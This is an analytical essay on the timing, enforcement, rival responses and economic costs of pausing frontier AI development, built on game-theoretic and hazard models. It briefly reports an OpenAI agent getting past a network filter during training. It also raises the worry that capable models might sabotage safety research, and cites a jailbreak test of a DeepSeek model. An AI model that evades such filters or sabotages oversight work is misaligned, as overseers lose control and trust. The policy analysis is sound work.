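m × A > w

Here m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of the models already in use. At the usual safety effort, with m at 0.086, the scenario gives:

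| Start of the pause | Hazard still ahead (A) | Hazard removed by a month's learning (m × A) | Hazard added by waiting (w) | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 1.39 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| Month 12 | 1.23 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| Month 15 | 1.04 | 0.090 | 0.053 | 0.036 |
| Month 17 | 0.66 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

An early month of pause is worth more because it protects against more of the later danger and because the models in use are still weak. The value of a month of pause reaches zero at month 15.9, or at month 16.7 if the freed research compute goes to safety and month 14.8 if all compute goes to customers.

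The AI Futures Project reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about timing. It wants most of the extra time late in the takeoff, when moving too quickly is most dangerous and smarter AI can help with safety research and governance. It therefore criticizes fixed limits on research compute, which produce most of their delay while AI is still relatively weak. But it does see one advantage in slowing down early if rivals can easily steal or copy American models, because keeping those models weaker for longer also holds the rivals back.

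In Gan's model, if a 12-month pause moves the freed compute to safety research, starting it later is no better even when that research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff. If half of early knowledge also loses its value by the end, the best time to start is month 9.2. A pause starting then leaves a risk of 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for one at the start. The case for waiting therefore depends on both assumptions, and the gain in this scenario is small.

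A legal limit on monthly hazard could push the start later still. Under the same assumptions, only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 would comply with a limit of 0.15 a month. Knowledge from an earlier pause would fade too much to protect against the final models, and a later pause would begin after the company had broken the limit.

The AI Futures Project also has to assume that the smarter AI is trustworthy enough to help. It would make companies use only older models in their research, partly to delay the point at which AI could sabotage the work. If the strongest models might do that, their safety research is hardest to trust during the months when they are most capable.

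A company or country may not be able to pause both early and late. Carlsmith describes a developer that slows down while ahead of its rivals as "burning a lead", and notes that the size of the lead limits how long it can do so. If the United States has a one-year lead, each month it uses to pause at the start leaves one less month for pausing near the end.

### Moving fast and then pausing briefly

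Bostrom would put the pause later still, after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it fully. The two main phases in his multiphase model are the time until such a system exists (Phase 1) and the pause itself (Phase 2). He expects a burst of safety progress at the start of Phase 2, once researchers can study the real system.

In most of his scenarios, the best Phase 2 lasts from a few months to a few years. Changing its length matters more than a similar change to Phase 1, and decision-makers may also have more control over it. If they could choose the length of both phases, in many scenarios it would be best to shorten Phase 1 and reach the burst sooner. In one case, the system would take five years to build by default, but the best launch is 1.3 years from now. If tests of the finished system are informative, he would use the results to decide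 when to launch instead of fixing a date in advance.

The reason to hurry through Phase 1 comes from the person-affecting view, applied here with later years discounted at 3 percent. The impersonal view gives little reason to rush to the burst, although pausing when it arrives could still be very valuable.

Bostrom's timing also requires that the finished system be safe to keep. In his model, the risk of catastrophe comes at launch, and a system waiting in a laboratory adds almost none. In Gan's scenario, the models at the end of a full-speed takeoff carry a state hazard of about 0.6 a month, so one more month of use would bring about a 45 percent chance of catastrophe. Part of the difference is that Gan's models are in general use. But models can also cause trouble before release, as when an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training in September.

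Under Binder's waiting rule, how much danger a company can accept while keeping the system depends on how fast research lowers the risk of launching it. If a launch today has a 20 percent risk and another month of research would remove 30 percent of that risk, waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of losing control during that month is below about 7 percent. Once the risk is down to 5 percent and research removes only 2 percent of it a month, the limit is about 0.1 percent. Pausing could therefore be worthwhile for the first few months and then stop being worthwhile, even if the company's security never changed.

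### How long a violator would need

All this advice assumes that whoever announces a pause can enforce it. The possibility of cheating is an argument for pausing earlier, because an earlier pause lengthens the breakout time, which is how long a violator would need to get from the permitted level to a dangerous one. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran used the same idea, aiming to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb.

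For AI, the breakout time shrinks quickly near the top because each model helps to build the next. Gan's takeoff equations give a rough idea of the time from the permitted level to AI that beats top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks:

| Where the pause stops AI | Violator with a leading company's compute | The same, after a year's pause | Violator with a tenth of that compute, at the start of the pause |
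|---|---|---|---|
| At the Automated Coder | 18 months | 11 months | 33 months |
| A quarter of the way up the capability scale | 7 months | 4 months | 16 months |
| Halfway up | 3 months | 1.5 months | 8 months |

If inspectors and governments need a year to discover a violation and respond, they could not safely stop AI development at the halfway point, even if the violator had only a tenth of a leading company's compute. A month of safety research at that point might be very valuable, but a pause there would be hard to enforce.

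An overhang makes this worse, because the violator's compute also grows during the pause. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a country six months behind a leader that has stopped. The country would need 12 months to catch up in secret at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months after two years. An agreement that left enough time to respond to a violation when it was signed might therefore leave too little later, even if everyone had obeyed it until then.

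Limiting chips as well as training would slow this and reduce the overhang when the pause ends. But the argument for an early stop depends on how long inspectors would take to detect a violation and how much compute a violator could hide. If they could find a secret project within weeks, a pause could start much later and still be enforceable.

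## Predicting how rival companies and countries respond

Rivals that haven't agreed to pause can continue openly, as China could if only the United States paused, or a company's competitors could if it paused alone. In the formula for comparing a pause with the baseline, R is the risk that rivals add by responding. Calculating R from a rival's expected schedule without a pause ignores how the pause would change that schedule. A rival that learns partly by copying the leader has less to copy once the leader stops. A rival that was racing out of fear has less to fear, and one that sees a new chance of winning may spend more.

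Broadly, a rival can match the pause, continue without catching up, or overtake the leader. If it matches, R is zero or negative, because the rival's dangerous models also arrive later. If it continues but stays behind, the leader keeps its time for safety work, but the rival's models remain a danger. If it overtakes, the outcome depends largely on how careful the rival is.

There is some evidence that rivals would join a slowdown and some that they would use it to catch up. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their strategic weapons, and nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Gan notes that both agreements had terms the parties could check. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. If so, China would probably still be behind after a six-month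 pause but ahead after a two-year one. A single company could pause for less time before being overtaken, because its American competitors are probably closer behind it than China is.

Theorists have also modeled how a self-interested rival would respond, beginning with Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, developers decide once how much safety to give up for speed, and the wish to finish first leads them to give up too much. Knowing more about each other's progress can make this worse.

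### When companies would slow down by choice

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two companies that react to each other over time. At every moment, each company chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable company is at or below the threshold. Above it, both companies face a risk of disaster that stays the same or rises as the distance grows. The companies care about a disaster only because it would permanently end both their profits.

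Profits rise with a company's own capability, at a rate α, and fall with its rival's, at a smaller rate β. If A₁ and A₂ are the two companies' capabilities, the first earns e^(αA₁ − βA₂) at each moment. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the actual, changing hazard. An equilibrium is a pattern of behavior in which neither company can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Fudenberg and Koh compare two such patterns, racing and pacing:

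| Effective hazard | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

Below the lower cutoff, the companies earn more if they both race than if they both pace. Above the upper cutoff, a company in the lead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Between the cutoffs, both companies would be better off if they both paced, but each prefers to race if the other is going to race.

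In one example from the paper, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, between the two cutoffs, and one company is slightly ahead. If the leader races, its future profits are worth 0.345 times its current rate of profit. If it slows down until the rival draws level, and the rival keeps racing, they are worth 0.340. By the same formulas, they are worth about 0.370 if the rival slows down too. The leader should therefore slow down if it thinks the chance that the rival will reciprocate is more than about 17 percent.

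The same hazard, profits and speed of safety research are compatible with the rival reciprocating or not. Even someone who measured all of them perfectly couldn't predict what the companies would do, because that depends on what each expects of the other. A public promise or a quarrel between executives could quickly change those expectations. A forecast halfway between the two outcomes, such as a rival slowing down by half as much as the leader hopes, describes neither equilibrium, so an estimator needs to include both outcomes and assign a probability to each.

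Rival companies are more likely to match a pause when the danger is high, which is also when a pause would reduce risk the most. Treating the rival's response and the pause's benefit as independent would therefore give too little weight to the case where the danger is high and the rival pauses too. This applies only if the companies recognize the danger.

Faster safety research also favors restraint. With the same profits and a constant hazard of 0.3 above the threshold, racing is the only equilibrium when g, the rate of safety progress, is 0.5. Racing and pacing are both equilibria when g is 0.8, and only pacing is when g is 0.9. When safety advances almost as fast as the fastest company could, racing offers little extra growth to compensate for the danger. Patient companies also have more reason to pace, because they give more weight to the high hazards late in a race.

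However, g is fixed in this model. In reality, a pause might increase funding for safety research, and a race might draw researchers away from it. The companies in the model also ignore harm to others, and restraint would be easier to sustain if they cared about it.

Even when pacing is an equilibrium, a leader already far above the threshold keeps racing, because it would give up too much growth while waiting for safety to catch up and would still be exposed to disaster in the meantime. In another version of the model, each company paces as long as the other does and races forever after any breach. The threat of a permanent race can restrain companies that would otherwise race, but in practice a single false accusation could end that restraint.

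### Models that rivals cannot see

Companies use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore consider the case where a model becomes visible, earns profits and creates risk only after a fixed lag. Before its rival can react, a company that secretly speeds up from g to 1 gains a lead of (1 − g) times the lag, and retaliation cannot take that lead away.

If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, the companies race whatever the lag. If it is above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag, because a company would hold back whatever its rival did. If it is between the cutoffs and never rises above the upper one, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough. With the same profits, the longest tolerable lag is about seven times as long at a constant hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. Pacing is therefore most fragile when companies think the danger is moderate, because even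 a little secrecy can then make cheating worthwhile.

Outside evaluators who can see internal models would shorten the lag, and Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can benefit from committing to them. Amodei's pacing plan begins with such evaluators. *Racing to the Precipice* finds that knowledge of a rival's progress can increase the danger, but in its model developers decide only once, so nobody can retaliate, and learning that a rival is close only gives a developer a reason to cut corners. When companies interact repeatedly, the same knowledge also lets them detect a breach. Evaluators might expose breaches with less of this danger if they report whether a company is keeping to the agreed pace without revealing how capable its models are.

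### When a moratorium suits both governments

Governments may value winning differently from companies. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing. A racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system, while a pausing state that wins has no such risk. A safe win is worth 1, and C is the harm from losing control, which falls on both states. W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the loser of a safe race gets nothing, and if W is 0, it does as well as the winner.

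The last input, σ, represents doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. As it rises, a state's capabilities have less influence on its chance of winning, and so does the speed it gains by racing. For two equally capable states, the published formulas reduce to two thresholds. A state pauses if it expects the other to pause when

C ≥ (W / 0.3) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) − 1

and pauses even if it expects the other to race when

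C ≥ (0.85W / 0.3) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) − 1

The formulas give these thresholds:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Doubt (σ) | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Between the two values, either outcome is possible, and which one occurs depends on trust. If the winner takes everything and doubt is low, losing control has to be nearly nine times as bad as a safe win is good before a state will stop regardless of what the other does. A smaller advantage for the winner lowers that figure, and greater doubt lowers it further.

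The outcome changes when one state is ahead. Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1, and the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both states made the same choice. Both then race if C is below about 1.4, and both pause if it is above about 3.6. In between, the leader pauses while the weaker state races. Deterring the weaker state takes a larger C because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. A lead therefore rules out a joint pause at some moderate values of C where equal states could have agreed on one, but makes a joint pause certain at higher values where equal states might still have raced.

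The model supports a narrower conclusion than the word "moratorium" suggests, because a state that pauses can still win. Its policy looks more like very careful development than a halt. In the model, one state always wins, so σ mostly measures the role of luck and leaves out the possibility that nobody can build superintelligence.

Nobody knows what value governments would give C. Roussel and colleagues argue that it is rising, and cite an American executive order on AI safety and a declaration by 28 countries, both from 2023. But President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Critics of a moratorium point to Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a plan for superintelligence in September 2025, with over $53 billion in investment. (Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which called the following month for a prohibition on superintelligence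 until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe.)

### How far ahead the United States is

The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) says that American models are at least several months ahead, but calls such estimates uncertain. According to Mint's *America versus China*, a Mozilla report puts the gap between the best proprietary American models and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, at 4.4 months. Many of those open-weight models are Chinese. The 4.4-month figure could overstate the American lead, because Chinese companies have begun to keep their best models proprietary, or understate it, if American companies have stronger models they haven't released.

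The American advantage in computing power suggests a longer lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) estimated that the United States had ten times as much compute as China, worth one to two years of progress. If Chinese models are only four to eight months behind, something else must be making up for part of the compute shortage. Anthropic attributes this to talented Chinese researchers, loopholes in the American export controls on chips, and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies and would benefit from tighter controls on them, but the AI Futures Project also thinks that much of China's progress comes from distillation and from American algorithms.

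This copying is why the project expects China to need about a year to close a gap of four to eight months. Gan describes the process with a simple equation. If a rival's own research adds a units of capability a month and copying closes a share δ of the gap G each month, it catches up with a halted leader in

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

Copying is fastest when the gap is wide. As the rival gets closer, there is less left to copy, and it increasingly has to rely on its own research. Gan's full model also lets compute and research speed grow, and gives these times for a rival that starts six months behind:

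| Share of the rival's initial progress that comes from copying | Months to catch up, at the start of the pause | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| 61% | 9.1 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| 41% | 7.6 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| 0% | 6.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The last two columns assume that the rival also stops at first and resumes later. Gan took the 12 months in the first row from the AI Futures Project and worked backward to the 81 percent, so the 12 months isn't independent support for the project's estimate. Nobody has measured the 81 percent, and if China copies less than that, a leader that pauses alone has less time, possibly only half as much.

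Copying is also an argument for slowing down, since weaker American models leave Chinese companies less to distill or steal. The AI Futures Project adds that American companies cannot yet keep out foreign intelligence services, so if they race to superhuman AI, China might have it soon afterward. Slowing down while improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most. But rivals could still distill existing models during a pause, and they would have more opportunities to do so if a rule made companies use all their compute to serve customers.

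Other policies can change the lead as much as a pause can. Astral Codex Ten argues that the AI safety laws under discussion in 2025 would add only 1 or 2 percent to training costs, while large-scale chip exports could cut the American compute advantage from tenfold to about twofold. If a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years and smaller advantages count in proportion on a logarithmic scale, a 2 percent loss of compute shortens the lead by three to six days, and the chip exports shorten it by 8 to 17 months. The small effect of modest safety laws therefore does not imply that a six-month pause would also have a small effect, but someone who rejects the pause because of China should object at least as strongly to the exports.

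### When the leader pauses alone

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* estimates the total risk from both countries during the takeoff, using the same invented scenario as before, in which the leader's own full-speed development carries a 75 percent risk. The rival starts six months behind and learns about safety half as fast. The results depend heavily on what happens when one country finishes the takeoff:

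| | Risk if the danger ends when the first country finishes | Risk if it continues until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| The leader pauses alone for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months and do safety research | 7% | 79% |

If only the leader pauses for a year, the risk falls by 51 percentage points in the first column and 5 in the second. The smaller figures in the first column hold only if the winner also ends the danger from the other country's AI, for instance by using its own AI for defense. An estimator has to decide whether that is realistic and whether the rival would accept it.

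Sharing safety research could matter more than keeping the lead. If the rival adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the one-year pause would lower the risk from 94 to 47 percent, even if the danger continued until both countries finished. The AI Futures Project's proposal to make companies publish safety research would therefore help abroad as well as at home if Chinese developers used the results.

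If both countries pause for 12 months, the risk in the first column is 27 percent, only two points lower than when the leader pauses alone. The main advantage of an agreement is that the pause can last longer, because a leader that pauses alone for more than 12 months falls behind.

Some of the domestic rules that the project prefers to a full pause do badly in Gan's scenario. A cap on monthly risk lowers the danger from the leader's own models from 75 to 65 percent, but raises the combined risk from 80 to 97 percent in the first column. A rule that companies may use only older models for AI research raises the combined risk to 87 percent. Both rules slow the leader late in the takeoff, which gives the rival time to develop very dangerous models. The project would let the United States speed up again if China were about to take the lead, which could prevent China from overtaking but wouldn't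 make the Chinese models safer.

A leader that is overtaken during a pause might regain the lead. In one case, the leader pauses for 36 months and the rival passes its paused models, but the leader still finishes the takeoff first, in month 39.6, because its research is much faster once it restarts. A temporary lead would still matter if the rival could use it, for example in a war or a cyberattack.

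### Checking that the other side has stopped

In the AI Futures Project's plan for an international pause, each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centers, and companies train models only in audited facilities. Governments that had not prepared these measures might have to switch off most of their AI chips for a while. Either way, inspectors would have to look for hidden chips.

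Gan uses a simple game to ask when two countries would pay for such checks. Each gets 2.5 units of value if both keep the agreement and 1 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if the other doesn't detect it in time, but only 1 if the other detects it and resumes racing. Cheating therefore has no expected advantage once the chance of detection reaches (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1), or about 32 percent.

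That chance depends on how long inspectors have. If monitoring would uncover a secret program at an average rate of m findings a month, the chance of detection within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). At the start of the pause, inspectors have 12 months, so 0.032 findings a month is enough. After 24 months, they have 5.7 months left and need 0.067 findings a month. At the assumed cost of monitoring, neither country will pay for more than 0.056, so the agreement stops being worthwhile in month 18.9.

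This date is very sensitive to the assumptions:

| Assumption | When the countries would keep an agreement |
|---|---|
| Main example | Until month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Until month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Both countries do equal safety research, and can verify it | Until month 25.5 |
| Catastrophe risks from the full scenario | From month 6.1 to month 10.4 |
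| The same, with a full-speed risk of 25% instead of 75% | Until month 0.1 |

The main example uses milder risks than the rest of Gan's scenario. Under the scenario's own risks, a race at the start would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a violation by restarting development, and the rival would know this. The threat to restart becomes believable after six months of safety research. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent, the threat is believable from the beginning, but the countries have less to gain from cooperating and soon refuse to pay for monitoring. The dates help show what an agreement depends on, but they don't predict how long one would last.

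Monitoring that deters cheating may still miss most of it. At a 32 percent chance of detection, a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68 percent of the time. To reduce that to 10 percent at the start of the pause, the countries would need six times as much monitoring, far more than either would pay for in this example. The lower level of monitoring is acceptable to an estimator who assumes that governments always follow their interests, but not to one who worries about a reckless leader or a government that misjudges the odds.

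Deterring a rival is harder when it has as much compute as the leader. If such a rival is six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example.

### The argument over China

Trump and Amodei agree that the United States should stay ahead of China. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) explains that Trump therefore rejects a slowdown, while Amodei wants companies to go slowly enough for safeguards to keep up but not so slowly that China closes the gap. Amodei would start with evaluators inside the companies, then seek coordination among companies in democracies, and then globally. Whether such a slowdown makes sense depends on the size of the lead and on how much a few extra months would improve safety. Someone who shares Amodei's goals could agree with him if they think the lead is eight months and safety research is productive,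 but side with Trump if they think the lead is two months.

Mint reports that China responded to Trump by warning that "confrontation and vicious competition" would make AI hard to govern. A government that wanted to match a pause might say this, but so might one that only wanted the United States to relax its export controls. China's willingness to admit inspectors would be much better evidence that it would match a pause.

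Anthropic argues that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead, and that tighter export controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It also argues that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without enough testing. The model by Roussel and colleagues only partly supports the claim about talks, since a state that is far behind can be harder to persuade to stop. If the talks failed, a larger lead would still give the United States more time to pause alone.

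Anthropic also gives reasons to think being overtaken would be dangerous. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluations. In an American government test using a common jailbreaking method, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These results concern misuse of existing models and are weaker evidence about whether a Chinese company would lose control of a much more capable one.

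China might not try to overtake the United States. According to Astral Codex Ten, China's strategy is to stay one or two years behind in models and win by using AI more widely, in factories, robots and drones, because its leaders are skeptical of superintelligence. If that is right, an American pause is less likely to make China speed up. But leaders who doubt that superintelligence is possible also have little reason to fear it, so they are less likely to match the pause. The AI Futures Project is more hopeful. It thinks China might follow an American slowdown because China also wants AI to be safe. Astral Codex Ten thinks a clear American commitment to safety could strengthen the Chinese officials who already want more caution.

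## Estimating the effects on profits, investment and market structure

How a company responds to a pause depends partly on what it could earn by carrying on. The economic losses that a pause would impose on customers, investors and workers are the E in the formula for comparing a pause with the baseline. Many of the people who supply figures for that formula would themselves gain or lose money from a pause.

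### What a company gains by going faster

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies that each choose how much of their compute to spend on capability research during the takeoff. Arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, which makes up half of what the industry will eventually be worth. The winner keeps the whole prize, but a catastrophe at any company ruins all three. Each company owns about a third of what a catastrophe would destroy, so it counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. The other two bear the rest, which Gan calls the hazard externality. (Harm to people outside the industry doesn't affect the companies' choices at all.)

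A racing company accepts another month of delay only if that month lowers cumulative hazard by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of the industry's value, and κ measures how much a month's head start improves a company's odds of winning. With three companies, r at 0.25 percent, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the hurdle is a fall in cumulative hazard of 0.083, or 8.3 percent, for each month of delay. The prize accounts for 7.5 points of that. If a common rule set the same research share for every company, nobody could get ahead. The companies would then accept a month of delay for a fall of only 0.25 percent, which is 1/33 of the racing hurdle and enough to compensate them for receiving their money later.

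| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may delay AI by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
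| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule here maximizes the companies' joint profits. On these assumptions, their shareholders would be better off with a takeoff of almost six years than 18 months. Most of that gain comes from avoiding a catastrophe, which the formula already counts under ΔP. In futures without a catastrophe, the extra 51 months cost the companies about 12 percent of their eventual value at a 3 percent discount rate, and E should include only that loss.

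Gan assumed, rather than measured, that companies spend half their compute on capability research, and then solved for a prize strong enough to explain that spending. With the fitted prize, a company a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning. If a head start mattered half as much, perhaps because customers switch easily to a better model, the companies would spend 8 percent of their compute on capability research and the risk would be 49 percent. If it mattered twice as much, they would race as fast as the model allows.

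The result also depends on how risky full speed is. If the risk is 25 percent, the racing hurdle is about seven times the common one, and Gan's equations imply that the common rule would lengthen the takeoff to about 48 months. If the risk is below about 12 percent, discounting and the hazard externality alone would make companies race at least as fast as Gan assumes.

The prize and the externality strengthen each other, because a company that ignores two-thirds of the danger responds three times as strongly to the prize. Making speed irrelevant to the prize lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent. Keeping the prize but making each company count all the danger it adds lowers the risk to 33 percent. Gan finds that publishing all capability research immediately would remove both problems, since nobody could get ahead and each company's research would advance everyone's models. But foreign rivals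 could read the research too, and any delay before publication would again give a head start to the company that did the research.

### What the White House accord leaves out

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord on September 29. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire outside auditors and set up an independent board committee to make sure problems get fixed. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though President Trump called it "morally binding."

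It also doesn't limit speed, so companies in Gan's model keep racing because each still gains as much from going faster. Suppose the audits led every company to raise its safety spending from 5 to 25 percent of compute. Research would rise from 50 to 75 percent, because the companies would use part of the added safety to go faster, and the risk would fall only to 54 percent. With the same safety spending and a common rule on research, the risk would be 4 percent.

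This reading may be too pessimistic. A board committee that delayed a training run until engineers fixed a fault would slow the company, even though the accord doesn't specify a pace of development. Gan's model doesn't cover how well the audits work, and the companies' first audits aren't due until the end of December.

Some companies have also slowed down without a rule. Grande (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that on November 30 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI both pointed to their own recent pauses. Short delays like these are compatible with Gan's model. A company already moving at its preferred speed loses very little from a small change, so its willingness to wait six weeks is weak evidence that it would wait a year. One company's restraint also achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three cut its research to the common-rule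 level, the others would slow only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk would fall to 57 percent, a reduction about a quarter as large as under the common rule.

### What customers would lose

In the paper on risk ceilings, Gan estimates the loss to customers. The value of AI services in a month is the square root of their quality multiplied by the compute that serves customers. Quality rises tenfold over the takeoff and compute doubles every six months. Gan adds up the monthly values, discounted at 3 percent a year, and compares the total under a policy with the total at full speed.

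Under the strictest policy, a company spends a year using all its compute for safety research. It then follows its original development path a year late, using only an eighth of its compute, and puts the rest into safety. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of five-year service value. The policy would keep monthly risk under a fixed limit even if the productivity of safety research were only 69 percent of Gan's fitted value.

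A regulator who was sure of the fitted value could meet the same limit with a smaller loss. The company would spend seven and a half months doing only safety research, then divide its compute between capability research (21 percent), safety (40 percent) and customers (39 percent) until the takeoff ended. This policy loses 4.1 percent of five-year value, the least of any policy of its kind.

The first row below applies the same formula to a plain year's halt with all compute going to customers, after which the company catches up:

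| Policy | Service value lost over two years | Over five years | Risk of catastrophe at the fitted productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year's halt, all compute for customers | 25% | 2% | 70% |
| Cheapest policy that meets the limit | 52% | 4.1% | 8% |
| Strictest policy | 100% | 13% | 2% |

The halt would give customers about 28 percent more value while it lasted. They would lose only afterward, when better models arrived late. Of the three, it harms customers the least and does the least for safety.

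The five-year losses look small because most of the value in the model comes in the last few years. Compute grows about a thousandfold in five years, and customers get full service again as soon as the takeoff ends. If compute stopped growing after month 30, the same lost services would come to about 9 percent of the five-year total under the policy with the smallest losses and 29 percent under the strictest. The formula also counts losing a service the same as never getting an improvement. For a hospital or a bank that had built its systems around AI, 30 months without it would be much worse than 30 months without an upgrade.

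Gan doesn't convert service value into money or weight it by the chance of survival. To include service value in E, an estimator still has to decide what the services are worth.

### The stock market and the wider economy

AI investment probably accounted for half of the roughly 2 percent growth in American GDP over the past year, according to Bloomberg Economics estimates in NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk*. If that investment stopped growing, the economy would lose about a percentage point of growth, and more if the investment fell, unless other spending replaced it.

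The stock market is even more exposed to a slowdown. The companies in the S&P 500 have gained nearly $33 trillion in value since late 2022, and 20 companies, most of them tied to AI, produced almost three-quarters of the index's rise. Anthony Saglimbene, chief market strategist at the investment firm Ameriprise, expects slower AI development to reduce capital spending and lower profit forecasts for the whole sector.

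But a crash could happen without a pause. On August 29, two weeks before Amodei called for a slowdown, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, warned that the Nasdaq 100 index could fall by as much as half if AI spending didn't pay off. Interest rates were already making that spending more expensive. The estimate should therefore count only the risk that a pause adds. If the index had a 20 percent chance of halving without a pause and a 40 percent chance with one, the expected cost of the pause would be 10 percent of the index's value, or less if the pause only brought forward a crash that was coming anyway.

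An estimator can also count the same loss twice by adding the fall in share prices to the lost profits. Shares fall because investors expect lower profits. Some of the loss may be a transfer from shareholders to customers, who would pay less if AI companies had to cut their prices because their models stopped improving.

Even a very large market loss is small compared with a substantial change in the risk of extinction. A loss of $33 trillion, spread over about 340 million Americans, is $97,000 each. At the value American regulators put on a life, that is about as bad as one extra percentage point of extinction risk. Someone who thinks a pause would lower the risk by five points can almost ignore the stock market, but someone who expects a reduction of only a tenth of a point has to take it into account.

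A columnist at Semafor disputes that a pause would do much economic damage. He argues that present models could support years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped today, provided companies built more data centers. Gan's formula gives this some support, because it implies that with the models frozen, the value of AI services would still double every year as compute quadrupled. But the column gives no estimate, and the doubling depends on investors continuing to pay for chips.

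### Why investment also changes the overhang

If investors agree with the columnist, they keep building data centers during the pause, so the economic loss is small but companies resume with a large overhang. If they agree with Saglimbene, they cut spending, so the economic loss is larger and the overhang is smaller. Combining the worst economic loss with the worst overhang is inconsistent, because the first requires investment to collapse and the second requires it to continue.

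Whether investment continues during a pause affects the risk. In Gan's scenario, with the usual safety spending, catching up after a year's pause raises the risk from 40 to 52 percent. If investment stopped and compute didn't grow during that year, companies would have no extra compute to catch up with. The fall in investment would hurt shareholders, but the risk would be 12 points lower than if companies caught up.

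Investment would probably not fall that quickly. NDTV reports that the four biggest spenders (Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) have almost $2.4 trillion in commitments for things like leases and energy, most of it for AI. Share prices could therefore drop on the day of the announcement while new data centers kept opening for months. A six-month pause might cause much of the economic damage and leave most of the overhang in place.

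A limit on research could even increase investment. Gan notes that a company allowed to use only a fixed share of its compute for research could buy more chips to regain its speed. The model leaves out this effect because compute in the model grows at the same rate under every rule.

If only American companies pause, lower investment would also shrink the American lead over China. Much of that lead consists of computing power, and a loss of confidence among American investors would give Chinese companies no reason to cut their own spending.

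### Whether a freeze protects the biggest companies

Smaller AI companies object that a slowdown would help the leaders. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, backed by the United Arab Emirates, estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's. He expects an industry-wide freeze to let whoever has the strongest model today dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, says a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of the few laboratories that already have the most compute, capital and distribution. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, says that if smaller rivals could not compete on quality, they would have to sell themselves to a leader or close.

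How far they are right depends on which companies the freeze restricts. If it stopped every company from advancing, Bellamy's six-month gap would last as long as the freeze. If it applied only to models beyond today's most advanced, his institute could use the time to catch up. That would narrow the technical gap, but the leaders would keep their other advantages, and Frosst's objection would still have force.

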